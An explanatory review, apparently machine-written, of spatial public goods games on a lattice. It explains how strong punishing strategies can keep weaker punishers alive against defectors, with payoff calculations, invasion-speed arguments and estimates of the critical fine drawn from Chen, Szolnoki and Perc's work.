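# Cooperation among different punishing strategies in spatial games: when mutual support is robust and when it is fragile

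## The public goods game on a lattice and its punishing strategies

A public goods game is a standard model of cooperation in groups. Each player either contributes a fixed sum to a common pool or contributes nothing. The pool is then multiplied by the synergy factor r, and every member of the group receives an equal share, including the defectors, who contributed nothing. When r is larger than 1 but smaller than the group size, the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by defecting. For example, in a group of five with r = 3.5, a player who contributes 1 gets only 0.70 back from that contribution.

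In the spatial version of the game, players sit at fixed points on a grid, play with those near them, and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Physicists and game theorists use it to study how cooperation spreads or collapses among players who do not plan ahead. Many versions add punishment, in which some contributors give up more of their own earnings to reduce those of defectors. Contributors may differ in how often they punish, and those who do so only occasionally may be too weak to survive against defectors on their own. In *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015) modelled whether these weaker punishers can survive because others punish more. In their simulations, some survived alongside stronger punishers, while others that were only slightly less inclined to punish died out.

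### The rules of the model

The players occupy an L × L square lattice whose opposite edges join, so every player has four neighbours, one each above, below, left and right. Each player and its four neighbours form a group of five. A player therefore belongs to the group centred on itself and the four centred on its neighbours. It plays one game in each group, and its payoff is the sum over all five.

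Because of this overlap, a player's payoff depends on the twelve other players in its five groups, eight of whom are two steps away. A punisher can therefore lower a defector's payoff without being next to it, and a contributor can benefit from a punisher it cannot copy. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) describes such shared memberships as effective links between players who are not directly connected. These links are also why the exact type of lattice matters less here than in games between pairs.

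Every site holds either a defector or a contributor from one of several classes. All contributors contribute 1 to each of their groups, and the classes differ only in how likely they are to punish. With T classes, numbered from 0, a contributor of class Ci punishes with probability i/(T − 1) when there are defectors in the group. Chen and colleagues mostly used six classes, C0 to C5, with probabilities rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At a given fine and synergy factor, a class counts as strong if it can beat defectors when no other class is present, and as weak if it loses to them.

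If at least one contributor in a group punishes, each defector in that group loses a fine, α. A second or third punisher does not raise the fine. It only lowers the bill for the others, because the total cost of punishing equals the total of the fines and the punishers split it equally. In a group of n players with nC contributors, of whom nP punish, each punisher pays

(n − nC)α / nP.

When a C1 and a C5 contributor punish in the same group, they bear the same cost. Punishers together lose as much as the defectors do, so a single punisher among four defectors loses four times the fine. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc had already used this cost rule in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014), where every contributor had the same chance of punishing. In their 2015 model, the readiness to punish is part of the strategy, so players can copy it from one another.

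Strategies spread by imitation. The simulation draws a player x at random, then one of its four neighbours, y, and works out their total payoffs, Px and Py. Player x takes over the strategy of y with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(Px − Py)/κ]).

The further y is ahead, the more likely x is to copy, and if the two have earned the same, the chance is one half. The constant κ sets the amount of noise. If it were close to zero, nobody would ever copy a worse strategy, and if it were very large, payoffs would hardly matter. Chen and colleagues fixed κ at 0.5, so a player copies a neighbour who is one unit ahead about 88 percent of the time and a neighbour who is one unit behind about 12 percent of the time. Because payoffs are sums over five games, gaps of several units are common, and a player copies a neighbour who is three units ahead almost every time. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology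 independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, interpret the copying of worse strategies as the result of bad decisions or unpredictable variation in payoffs.

Players change strategy only by imitation, so a strategy that has disappeared cannot come back. In each Monte Carlo step, every player has, on average, one chance to copy a neighbour. In the standard starting position, defectors hold a random half of the sites and the six classes divide the other half equally, at about 8 percent of the lattice each. Chen and colleagues ran simulations of ten thousand to a million steps on lattices with 120 to 600 sites on a side.

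### Payoffs inside one group

Chen and colleagues used r = 3.5 and α = 0.42 for their main demonstrations. With these values, a group of three contributors and two defectors contributes 3 in total. Multiplying by r gives a pool of 10.5, so each of the five players receives 2.10. Without punishment, a defector keeps the full 2.10, while a contributor nets 1.10 after subtracting its contribution of 1.

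If one contributor punishes, each defector drops to 1.68. The punisher covers both fines, 0.84 in all, and ends with 0.26, while the other two contributors still have 1.10 each. If all three contributors punish, each pays 0.28 and ends with 0.82. Each defector has 1.68 in both cases, still more than any contributor.

Punishment narrows the defectors' lead only when contributors outnumber defectors. Each punished defector loses α, and the contributors together lose α for every defector present, so their average loss is α multiplied by the ratio of defectors to contributors. When defectors are in the majority, this average loss exceeds α and the lead grows. The following figures, calculated from the payoff rules, are for groups in which every contributor belongs to C5. Without punishment, the defector's lead would be 1 in every row.

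| Contributors in a group of five | Payoff of each defector | Payoff of each contributor | Defector's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.380 | 1.695 | 0.685 |
| 3 | 1.680 | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 0.980 | −0.230 | 1.210 |
| 1 | 0.280 | −1.980 | 2.260 |

Chen and colleagues saw something similar on the lattice in the 2014 simulations when all contributors punished every time. Single defectors deep inside the punishers' territory struggled to spread because many punishers shared the cost of fining them. Along the front, where punishers faced many defectors at once, the cost became prohibitive.

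Within each of these groups, contributors earn no more than defectors, so they would lose everywhere if players compared only their earnings from the same game. But the copying rule compares totals over five games, and two neighbours share only two of their five groups. Each neighbour's other three groups can be very different, so a player's position on the lattice matters.

### Why clustering helps contributors

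Without punishment and with r = 3.5, a contributor whose five groups contain only contributors earns 5r − 5 = 12.5. A lone contributor surrounded by defectors earns r − 5 = −1.5, and a defector whose groups contain only defectors earns 0. So contributors in a block together earn far more than defectors in a block together, although any single contributor would earn even more by defecting.

A lone defector among contributors earns the highest possible payoff, 4r, or 14, so its neighbours are likely to copy it. Once one does, each of the two defectors has one fewer contributor in two of its groups, and both their payoffs fall to 12.6. Further copying lowers their payoffs again. Each new contributor, by contrast, raises the payoffs of those around it. The advantage that contributors gain by clustering together is known as network reciprocity.

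Whether a block of contributors grows or shrinks depends mainly on what happens at its edge. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) gives a simple way to estimate which side advances. The method compares the payoffs of a contributor and a defector who face each other across a single step in an otherwise straight boundary. The contributor's five groups hold 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 contributors, so its payoff is 3r − 5. The defector's groups hold 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so its payoff is 2r. The two payoffs are equal at r = 5. At r = 3.5 the contributor has 5.5 and the defector 7, and a contributor that compares itself with this defector switches to defection with a probability of about 95 percent.

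However, that estimate is too pessimistic about contributors. It follows only one kind of move along one shape of boundary. Szolnoki and Perc left out the others because they move the boundary less and would have made the calculation unmanageable. In full simulations without punishment, contributors survive at values of r well below 5. Pictures of the lattice in the 2014 study by Chen and colleagues suggest how. Contributors form small, compact clusters with ragged edges, which give defectors many openings. But a defector who gets in soon has mostly defectors around it and nobody left to exploit, so the advance stops, leaving new irregularities in the edge for the next defector. The invasions and the stalling balance, so contributors and defectors coexist.

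*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reports two thresholds for this unpunished game on the square lattice. Contributors survive only if r is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors only if r is above 5.49, so the two coexist between these values. In a well-mixed population, where every group is a fresh random sample of all players, there is a single threshold. With groups of five, everybody ends up defecting if r is below 5 and contributing if it is above 5. The lattice therefore helps contributors survive, but it also lets some defectors persist at values of r where they would vanish from a well-mixed population.

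Perc and colleagues treat r = 3.74 as a benchmark that separates harsh conditions from lenient ones. Chen and colleagues closely studied one value on each side of it. At r = 3.5, a population of C0 contributors and defectors always ends in defection, so C0 contributors can survive only if others punish. At r = 4.0, C0 contributors can coexist with defectors without help from punishers.

The thresholds depend on the lattice, the group size and the level of noise. When Szolnoki and colleagues varied the noise in 2009, they found that with groups of five, contributors needed a lower r the closer copying came to being error-free. The thresholds also come from simulation rather than proof. In *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) derived some of the boundaries for a close relative of the game. In their version, players are on a random network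 with four neighbours each, and collect a payoff from one group instead of five. Contributors then survive above r = 2.5 if there is no noise, and this boundary moves towards 5 as the noise becomes very large. Below r = 5/3 they die out at any level of noise. These figures don't carry over to the lattice with five overlapping groups, but they support the same explanation, that contributors can persist because they cluster and that heavy noise removes most of that advantage.

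### The second-order free-rider problem

Punishment might help contributors below the threshold, but punishing is itself a contribution, and players can leave it to others. In the group of three contributors and two defectors above, a contributor who did not punish while another did kept 1.10, and the punisher kept 0.26. Both benefit equally if defectors become rarer. Someone who contributes but does not punish is a second-order free-rider, and C0 is this strategy in the model of Chen and colleagues.

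The intermediate classes free-ride part of the time. Suppose the three contributors are C0, C3 and C5, again with two defectors, r = 3.5 and α = 0.42. C5 always punishes, so the defectors always pay the fine. C3 joins in 60 percent of the time and then bears half of the cost. On average C0 earns 1.10, C3 about 0.85 and C5 about 0.51. The more reliably a contributor punishes, the less it earns from this group, and a class that punishes less often may look more like a burden than an ally to one that punishes more often.

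In a well-mixed population, this usually makes punishment fail in two stages, as *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains. Contributors who do not punish gradually displace those who do, and once punishers are scarce, nothing protects the remaining contributors from defectors.

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, showed how hard it is to escape this, even when punishment is inexpensive. They simulated 100 players in randomly drawn groups of five, with r = 3. A punisher paid 0.3 to impose a fine of 1, a much better rate than the one-for-one exchange in the lattice model. Players mostly imitated successful others and occasionally switched strategy at random. When participation was compulsory, defectors took over in the long run, even if all players started as punishers. With no defectors to fine, punishers and cooperators who don't punish earn the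 same, so a single non-punisher can take over by luck, with a chance of 1 in 100. After that, defectors meet no resistance. But when players could stay out of the game for a small fixed income, the population consisted of punishers 72 percent of the time.

Their result does not cover every well-mixed model with punishment. In the 2014 model of Chen and colleagues, no contributor can permanently opt out of punishing, and both full cooperation and full defection are stable. Theorists are still looking for other ways around the problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) examines when a multiplier that varies with the mix of strategies in the group weakens the second-order free-riders.

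On a lattice the first stage of the decline need not happen, because punishers do not have to meet the non-punishers who free-ride on them. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, simulated peer punishers, contributors who incur the cost of punishing only when their group contains a defector. Each punisher imposes its own fine, so several punishers hurt a defector more than one does. Starting from a random mixture, the two kinds of contributor soon gathered in separate clusters with defectors between them, and each kind then faced the defectors alone. With a suitable ratio of fine to cost, the punishers did better against the defectors and moved into ground that defectors had taken from the non-punishers, until no non-punishers were left.

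## One punishing class alone against defectors

When a punishing class faces the defectors alone, its success depends on its invasion speed, which is how fast and in which direction its boundary with the defectors moves. If a weak class retreats slowly, a stronger class elsewhere on the lattice may have time to eliminate the defectors before the weak class dies out.

### Simulations of single classes

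In 2015, Chen and colleagues let single punishing classes compete with defectors at r = 3.5 and α = 0.42, on a lattice of 100 × 100 players. C5 started with only 8 percent of the sites and spread until no defectors were left. C4, which punishes 80 percent of the time, also beats defectors at these values. C3, which punishes 60 percent of the time, died out even though it started with the majority of the sites.

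The success of C5 from such a small start depends on the lattice. A population with a single class follows the same rules as the 2014 model, in which all contributors punished with the same probability p. Chen and colleagues also analysed that model for well-mixed populations and found that when r is smaller than the group size, contributors who make up half of the population or less always decline, however large the fine and however often they punish. On a lattice, contributors who make up only 8 percent of the whole population can still be a majority locally.

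To compare invasion speeds, Chen and colleagues ran C2, C3 and C5 separately against defectors for up to 100,000 Monte Carlo steps, starting from compact areas. They plotted each class's share of the lattice minus the defectors' share. All three classes gained a little ground at first. C5 then eliminated the defectors, while C2 collapsed quickly. C3 also lost, but it lasted much longer than C2.

Chen and colleagues attribute the early gains to the straight edges of the starting areas, which gave every class a "strong temporary phalanx". As players copied one another across these edges, the boundary became irregular, and C2 and C3 began to lose. The curves measure the boundary's speed only indirectly, because a long boundary that moves slowly can change the shares as much as a short one that moves fast. However, they do distinguish two weak classes that have the same final state.

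### How the shape of the boundary matters

The payoff rules show why a straight boundary favours contributors. Consider a C5 punisher in the front row. Its five groups hold 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1 contributors. In each of the three groups with four contributors, it pays a quarter of one fine. In the last group it is alone with four defectors and pays for all four fines. The defector opposite belongs to groups with 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0 contributors, and pays a fine in four of them. The punisher's lead is

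(18r/5 − 5 − 19α/4) − (7r/5 − 4α) = 11r/5 − 5 − 3α/4,

or about 2.4 at r = 3.5 and α = 0.42. The same calculation with average fines and costs gives a lead of about 2.6 for C2 and C3, and 2.7 for C0. So every class has the advantage on a straight boundary, including the classes that later die out.

However, the advance makes the boundary uneven. A defector that copies the C5 punisher opposite becomes a lone punisher in front of the line, with defectors on three sides. It earns −0.17, while the defectors on either side of it earn 4.62, so it is likely to switch back if it compares itself with one of them. Defectors can also get behind the line. The following figures, calculated from the payoff rules for r = 3.5, give a C5 punisher's payoff minus a neighbouring defector's in four positions.

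| Position of the two players | No fine | α = 0.42 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing each other across a straight boundary | 2.70 | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| Lone defector deep in the punishers' territory, and a punisher next to it | −2.90 | −1.01 | 6.10 |
| Lone punisher in front of a straight boundary, and a defector beside it | −2.90 | −4.79 | −11.90 |
| Punisher at the end of a step in the boundary, and the defector in front of it | 2.00 | 0.57 | −4.83 |

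Fines change little on a straight boundary, greatly help punishers deep in their own territory, and harm them at exposed points. This fits what Chen and colleagues saw on the lattice in 2014.

Corners and straight edges can also favour opposite strategies when nobody punishes. *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* (2018) describes a simpler game between cooperators and defectors, where b is the temptation to defect. When b is between 9/5 and 2, a square block of nine defectors expands at its corners, while cooperators invade the middle of each straight edge. Neither strategy therefore has a single invasion speed that applies to every shape of boundary.

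### Why punishment can be too severe or too frequent

In the 2014 simulations, Chen and colleagues found that a higher fine could either help or harm punishers. They varied α and p at r = 3.6, 3.9 and 4.2. When they raised either one and kept the other fixed, the share of contributors rose to a maximum and then fell. The effect was most pronounced at r = 3.6.

The positions in the table suggest why severity has an optimum. With no fine, a lone defector deep inside a cluster earns 2.90 more than its neighbours and easily spreads. At r = 3.5, a fine of about 0.64 removes this lead if the neighbours always punish. A higher fine adds little protection there because the defector is already behind, but punishers at the edge lose more as the fine rises. A punisher at the end of a step does better than the defector in front of it only while α is below about 0.59. Above that, it may copy this defector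 as well as the one beside it.

An intermediate punishment frequency p works best for a related reason. A defector pays the same fine whether one contributor punishes or four do. If each of four contributors punishes half of the time, at least one does so with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, so a lone defector among them is still fined almost every time. Meanwhile, the average punishment cost for a contributor alone with four defectors falls from 4α to 2α. At p = 0.1, however, four contributors punish a lone defector only about 34 percent of the time.

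Pictures of the lattice at r = 4 and α = 2 show the combined effect. Chen and colleagues started each run from a random, equal mix of contributors and defectors. Without punishment, the two coexisted. When every contributor always punished, defectors took over. When contributors punished with probability 0.5, their clusters kept smooth edges and they eliminated the defectors.

The best punishing frequency depends on the fine. At α = 0.42 and r = 3.5, the classes that punish most often are the strong ones. As the fine rises at the same r, some classes that could beat defectors become vulnerable to them. Chen and colleagues (2015) report that contributors who punish very often win only in a limited range of intermediate fines, and that at high fines only a fairly narrow band of punishing probabilities leads to full cooperation.

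Chen and colleagues found no such optimum in a well-mixed population with the same cost rule. Higher values of α and p only widened the range of starting shares from which contributors took over. Contributors there need a majority to win, and once they have one, the average group has enough of them to make punishment worthwhile. On a lattice, even a large majority has an edge where some punishers are locally outnumbered.

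In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) later tested directly whether punishment does more good in some groups than in others. Some punishers in their model followed a conditional rule. In one version, these punishers doubled both their fine and their own cost in groups where at least half of the members contributed (three or more in a group of five). In the other, they doubled both in groups with fewer contributors. The lattice also held defectors, non-punishing cooperators and punishers with a fixed fine.

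With r = 2.5 and a basic cost of 0.4 for each act of punishment, defectors lost their dominance at a basic fine of about 0.46 in the first version and 0.54 in the second. Extra punishment was therefore effective in groups where most members contributed, as the payoff calculations would suggest. In the second version, the conditional punishers nearly disappeared, and the punishers with a fixed fine drove out the defectors once the fine was high enough.

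Lee and colleagues also repeated their runs with a lattice divided into uniform blocks of 20 × 20 players, so that the strategies first met along straight boundaries. The threshold in the second version fell from 0.54 to about 0.51. They concluded that the two versions differed partly because the boundaries roughened. Their model has more strategies, less noise and a different cost rule, so its thresholds do not apply to a single punishing class in the model of Chen and colleagues. But the result supports the view that straight boundaries help punishers.

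### Estimating the critical fine

Chen and colleagues explained why high fines harm punishers with an estimate based on payoffs at a step in the boundary. Szolnoki and Perc used the same kind of estimate in 2012, but Chen and colleagues applied it to contributors who always punish and considered two moves instead of one. The defector in the corner of the step has two punishing neighbours, one at the end of the step and one in the row behind. The step moves forward if the defector copies the punisher in the row behind, and back if the punisher at the end copies the defector.

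The payoffs of the three players are as follows:

- The corner defector earns 2r before punishment, as in the 2012 estimate. It pays four fines, which leaves 2r − 4α.
- The punisher at the end of the step earns 3r − 5 before punishment, also as in 2012. Its costs in the groups with 4, 3, 2 and 1 contributors are α/4, 2α/3, 3α/2 and 4α, which leaves 3r − 5 − 77α/12.
- The punisher in the row behind has 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 contributors in its five groups. Its costs are α/4, α/4 and 3α/2, so it earns 4r − 5 − 2α.

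The two punishers earn 7r/2 − 5 − 101α/24 on average. Subtracting the defector's payoff gives the estimate of Chen and colleagues for the punishers' average lead,

3r/2 − 5 − 5α/24.

This lead is zero at the critical fine

αc = (24/5)(3r/2 − 5).

The punishers should advance when α is below αc, and the defectors should advance when it is above. The term in α is small because the 4α that the defector loses to fines and the average of about 4.21α that the punishers lose to costs nearly cancel. The punisher at the end of the step incurs more than half of its costs in the one group where it alone faces four defectors.

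The estimate predicts the direction of the effect correctly but puts the critical fine far too high. At r = 4 the formula gives 4.8, but in the simulations of Chen and colleagues, contributors who always punish already lose at α = 2. At r = 3.6 the formula gives 1.92, but these contributors already lose at α = 1. The true critical fine is therefore less than half the estimate at r = 4 and at most slightly more than half at r = 3.6.

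The formula also fails when the fine is zero. At r = 3.5, the estimated lead is then 0.25, which would mean that contributors can advance without punishment, but in simulations they die out at any r below 3.74. Because the estimated lead only falls as α rises, the formula covers the declining half of the curve but does not account for why a moderate fine helps punishers.

The calculation gives mixed results for the different classes. Replacing the certain fines and costs with their averages for each class gives an estimated lead, at r = 3.5 and α = 0.42, of 0.40 for C2, 0.34 for C3 and 0.16 for C5. All three should therefore advance, with C2 doing best, but in the simulations C2 does worst and only C5 survives. At r = 4 and α = 2, the same calculation gives 1.59 for contributors who punish half of the time, 1.00 for those who never punish and 0.58 for those who always do. They succeed in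 that order in the 2014 simulations, but those who always punish lose even though their estimate is positive. The calculation works better when the fine is high and the cost at the edge matters most.

One reason for these errors is that the copying rule responds little to differences between large payoff gaps. At r = 3.5 and α = 0.42, the corner defector earns 2.84 less than the punisher in the row behind and 2.52 more than the punisher at the end of the step. In either pair, the lower earner copies the other more than 99 percent of the time when it compares payoffs. The step therefore moves forward and back at almost the same rate, and other moves can decide which side gains ground. Chen and colleagues left these other moves out as much less likely, but when a defector facing a straight stretch of the boundary compares payoffs with the punisher opposite, it also copies that punisher more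 than 99 percent of the time. What happens to the new punisher depends on further moves that the estimate does not include.

In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) derived equations for how the shares of any number of strategies change on networks where every player has the same number of neighbours. They used these equations to calculate how strong punishment must be before defectors die out or the strategies begin to replace one another in a cycle. The equations assume an infinite population and weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly influence whom players copy. In the simulations of Chen and colleagues, payoffs often determine this almost completely, so the equations may reproduce the general pattern of outcomes but not the exact critical fines. Wang and colleagues report such qualitative agreement with earlier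 simulations under stronger selection.

### When the cost does not rise with the fine

In the model of Chen and colleagues, α sets both the fine and the cost, so raising the fine also raises the cost. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) set the two separately in *Punish, but not too hard*, where each punisher fines every defector in the group f/4 and bears a cost of c/4 for each one.

They simulated peer punishers together with defectors and non-punishing cooperators at r = 3.8. At a fixed cost, the total share of contributors never fell as the fine rose. With c = 0.1, for example, a rising fine first allowed the punishers to replace the non-punishing cooperators. The defectors then gradually became rarer and disappeared at a fine of about 0.33. Raising the fine further made no difference. Helbing and colleagues varied both the fine and the cost between 0 and 1, and found that a sufficiently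 high fine let the punishers win at any cost in that range.

The title of their paper refers to a different result, a decline in cooperation at high fines that occurred only in their simulations with punishing defectors, who depend on a particular balance with the cooperators they exploit. In 2015, Chen and colleagues used the same phrase from the title for the decline of C3, C4 and C5 at high fines. They argued that the cost of punishing then harms the punishers more than the fines harm the defectors. In the model of Helbing and colleagues, this cannot happen to peer punishers when only the fine rises, because their costs stay the same.

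The same calculation at the step in the boundary shows how much depends on the cost rule. Suppose that punishers still share the bill as in the model of Chen and colleagues, but that each fined defector costs them a separate amount γ instead of α. Their average lead becomes

3r/2 − 5 + 4α − 101γ/24.

A higher fine now always helps them. The decline at high fines therefore depends on the assumption that the cost rises with the fine.

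That assumption may not be sufficient, however. Under the rules of Helbing and colleagues, the average lead at the same step is

3r/2 − 5 + 5f/2 − 15c/8.

If c and f are equal, the punishers in each group together pay as much as the defectors lose, as they do in the model of Chen and colleagues. Yet the lead grows by 5f/8 as c and f rise together. The models differ in the cost of punishing alone. A single punisher among four defectors pays c in this model and imposes a quarter of the full fine on each, whereas in the model of Chen and colleagues it pays 4α and imposes the full fine on all four. High fines therefore seem to do harm only if the total cost of punishment also stays the same however few punishers share it.

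Simulations offer only limited support for this second condition. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) reports that, without mutations, peer punishers take over the whole lattice at r = 3.5 when cost and fine are both 0.6. Punishment can therefore succeed when its cost equals the fine. But C5 can also win at moderate fines in the model of Chen and colleagues, so a result at one moderate value does not show whether the two rules produce different outcomes when cost and fine are both much higher.

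An experiment with people also found that milder punishment can be preferable. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly*, compared mild and severe punishment in a snowdrift game, another model of the conflict between individual and shared interests. Even when both kinds cost the punisher the same, severe punishment was more effective only if cooperation was very unlikely without punishment. Where cooperation was likely, mild punishment worked as well and left the players with higher average payoffs. Chen and colleagues cite this experiment to support their finding that smaller fines can be better, but a cost that rises with the fine cannot explain the experimental result. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest a psychological reason, that small fines may motivate people to cooperate while large ones can have a paralysing effect.

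## How a strong punisher keeps a weaker one alive

At r = 3.5 and α = 0.42, C2 and C3 both lose to defectors on their own, but C3 loses much more slowly. Because of this difference, C3 survived when Chen and colleagues added C5 to the lattice, while C2 still died out.

### C3 and C2 beside C5

In the run with C3, defectors held half of a 100 × 100 lattice, and C3 and C5 shared the other half. The defectors gradually disappeared, and C3 ended with almost half of the lattice.

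C3 and C5 together started with half of the lattice, so C3 must have started with less than half. Its share therefore fell little overall and may have grown. Its final share is not permanent, however, because without defectors to punish, C3 and C5 earn the same, and their shares drift at random until one class holds every site.

Chen and colleagues then set up a similar run with C2 in place of C3. C2 died out first, and C5 then eliminated the defectors on its own. They report that C5 always takes over the whole lattice in such runs, and for this reason they call the cooperation between punishing classes "rather fragile". So a class's weakness alone is not enough to predict whether it will survive beside a strong one.

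Chen and colleagues chose a small lattice to make the pictures clear. On small lattices, a strategy can disappear by chance even though it would survive on a larger one. Szolnoki and Perc (2013) warn against such accidental extinctions in *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation*, and used lattices with 400 to 3,200 sites on a side to measure the shares of four strategies. C3 also survived at the same fine when all six classes were present, so the small pictured run is not the only evidence for its survival.

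### All six classes together

Chen and colleagues ran the six classes together at r = 3.5 with fines between 0 and 3, starting each run from the standard random mixture. Contributors survived when the fine was above 0.40 and took over the whole lattice when it was 0.42 or higher.

C3 survived in the mixture at a fine of 0.42, but some other weak classes died out before the defectors did, even where contributors took over.

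In the mixture, the total share of contributors never fell as the fine rose, whereas in the single-class runs high fines make some classes vulnerable to defectors again. Chen and colleagues found that some of the classes in a mixture can beat defectors at any high fine. A milder class can therefore still beat defectors when the fine makes punishing too costly for C5. C5 is then a weak class itself and may need the milder class to survive.

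Even C0, which never punishes, held a considerable share of the final population in the six-class runs at high fines, although it dies out quickly against defectors alone at r = 3.5. Nobody pays fines in a population of only C0 and defectors, so a higher α cannot slow C0's decline there. The punishing classes must have kept C0 alive, either by removing the defectors sooner or by fining those near C0.

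Where one class eventually filled the lattice, Chen and colleagues averaged the final shares over 20 to 100 runs. An average share of 20 percent for C0 could therefore mean that it filled the lattice in a fifth of the runs and was absent from the rest. The average is still a fair measure of how much of C0 was left when the last defector disappeared, because a class's chance of filling the lattice by random drift equals its share at that point.

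### The race between extinction times

Chen and colleagues use invasion speeds to explain why C3 survives and C2 dies out. Defectors invade both classes, while C5 invades the defectors. A weak class survives if C5 eliminates the defectors before they eliminate it, which happens with C3 but not with C2.

A simple calculation illustrates the race. The numbers are invented and do not come from the simulations. Suppose that a strip of defectors of width d lies between a strong class and a block of a weak class of width w. The strong class advances into the strip at speed s, and the weak block retreats from it at speed v. The strip narrows at a rate of s − v, so it closes after a time of d/(s − v). By then the block has lost a width of v times this period. It survives if

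w > d·v / (s − v).

Suppose the strip is 50 sites wide, the weak block is 25 sites wide, and the strong class advances 2 sites per unit of time. If the weak block retreats at 0.5 sites per unit of time, the strip closes after about 33 units, when the block has lost about 17 sites and still has 8. If the block retreats at 1 site per unit of time, the strip would need 50 units to close, but the block is gone after 25.

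Doubling the block's speed of retreat triples the width it needs, from about 17 sites to 50, because the block loses ground faster and the strong class has further to go. A fairly small difference between two weak classes can therefore decide which one survives, as it seems to have done for C2 and C3. If the weak block retreats as fast as the strong class advances, it dies out however wide it is.

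The same condition can be written as

w/v > (d + w)/s.

The left side is the time that the weak block lasts, and the right side is the time that the strong class needs to cross the strip and all the ground on which the block started. The result depends only on the arrangement of the areas and the ratios between the widths and between the speeds, so the same layout at ten times the size would give the same result. If the block had such a strip on both sides, each with a strong class beyond it, it would lose ground at both edges. It would then need about 33 sites to survive at a retreat speed of 0.5, so the block of 25 sites would die out.

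On the actual lattice, the speeds are not constant. Straight starting boundaries give a weak class a head start before its retreat begins. This may partly explain why C3 lost so little ground beside C5.

*Gradual learning supports cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) describes a more direct way to measure a front's speed than the one Chen and colleagues used. In a pairwise game, cooperators and defectors start in separate areas, and the growth of the winner's area gives the speed of the front.

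C3 probably retreats slowly because it is close to being a strong class. In *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011) found that, with r = 2 and a cost of 0.8 for each act of punishment, the boundary between peer punishers and defectors stands still on average at a fine of about 0.997. Defectors advance at lower fines and peer punishers at higher ones. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the direction also depends on how often contributors punish. At α = 0.42, it changes somewhere between the punishing frequencies of C3 (60 percent) and C4 (80 percent). C3 is therefore nearer than C2 to the frequency at which the boundary would stand still.

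However, a class's speed in a single-class run may change when other classes are present. Szolnoki and colleagues also found conditions in which non-punishing cooperators settled along the boundary between peer punishers and defectors and reversed the direction in which the boundary moved.

A similar race had appeared in 2012 in a model without punishment. Szolnoki and Perc simulated defectors, unconditional cooperators and four types of conditional cooperator, who contributed only if at least one, two, three or four others in the group were willing to cooperate. At a very low synergy factor, defectors eliminated every type of cooperator except the most cautious, which required four willing partners. The most cautious type had been spreading from the start, but too slowly to prevent the other cooperators from dying out, and it then eliminated the defectors.

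At a synergy factor of r = 4.5, all five types of cooperator were still present when the defectors disappeared. This resembles the survival of C3 beside C5, but it is weaker evidence that one strategy kept another alive, because every type could withstand the defectors without help at that value of r.

The weaker punishers also survive only if the defectors are eliminated completely. In their 2013 model, Szolnoki and Perc compared two kinds of punisher at r = 3.5. Unconditional punishers always imposed the full fine, while conditional punishers fined defectors more heavily the more punishers there were in the group. For both, the cost of punishing rose with the fine. When the fine was high enough to eliminate the defectors, both kinds could remain, and the outcome between them depended on random drift. At lower fines, the more effective kind coexisted with defectors, who kept displacing the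 less effective kind until it died out.

### Time gained and direct protection

C5 can help C3 in two ways. It can eliminate defectors elsewhere on the lattice, which gives C3 more time even if the two classes never meet. It can also protect C3 directly in groups that contain both classes, because C5 fines the defectors whether or not C3 does, and bears an equal share of the cost when C3 also punishes.

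The figures below illustrate that last point for a group of two contributors and three defectors at r = 3.5 and α = 0.42. Calculated from the payoff rules, they give the defectors' average lead over a contributor of each class, both when the other contributor belongs to the same class and when it belongs to C5.

| Class | Defector's lead beside the same class | Defector's lead beside C5 | Reduction |
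|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C2 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| C3 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The less often a class punishes, the more it gains from having a C5 punisher in its group. The order is the same in groups with three or four contributors. At this fine, however, the time gained seems to explain the outcome better than direct protection does. C2 died out and C3 survived, as their speeds of retreat would suggest, although direct protection should have benefited C2 more.

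The experiment does not separate the two kinds of help, however. C3 and C5 could meet, and when they did, C5 punished defectors in the groups they shared. To measure the effect of time alone, one could keep the two classes apart until the defectors have gone, or cancel the fines that C5 imposes in groups containing C3. Chen and colleagues show that C3 survives beside C5 and resists defectors for longer than C2 does, but they do not show how well C3 would survive without direct protection.

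Direct protection should matter more at high fines. If someone else in the group punishes, a C0 player loses 1 by contributing and each defector loses α, so C0 earns more than the defectors in that group once α is above 1. Helbing and colleagues likewise noted that cooperators who do not punish can do better than defectors when the fine is large enough. Direct protection could explain part of C0's considerable share at high fines in the six-class runs, although faster elimination of the defectors could also contribute.

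But this protection lasts only while the classes stay close together. In one of their 2014 simulations, Chen and colleagues mixed non-punishing cooperators with contributors who always punished, at r = 3.6 and α = 1. The non-punishers could invade the defectors' territory only right next to punishers. They soon advanced too far from the punishers, and the defectors drove them back.

Even without such an advance, different types of punishers tend to separate. In a 2013 simulation by Szolnoki and Perc, defectors surrounded a mixed area of conditional and unconditional punishers. After 100 Monte Carlo steps, the two types had begun to form separate patches. By 1,000 steps, they occupied isolated areas with defectors between them.

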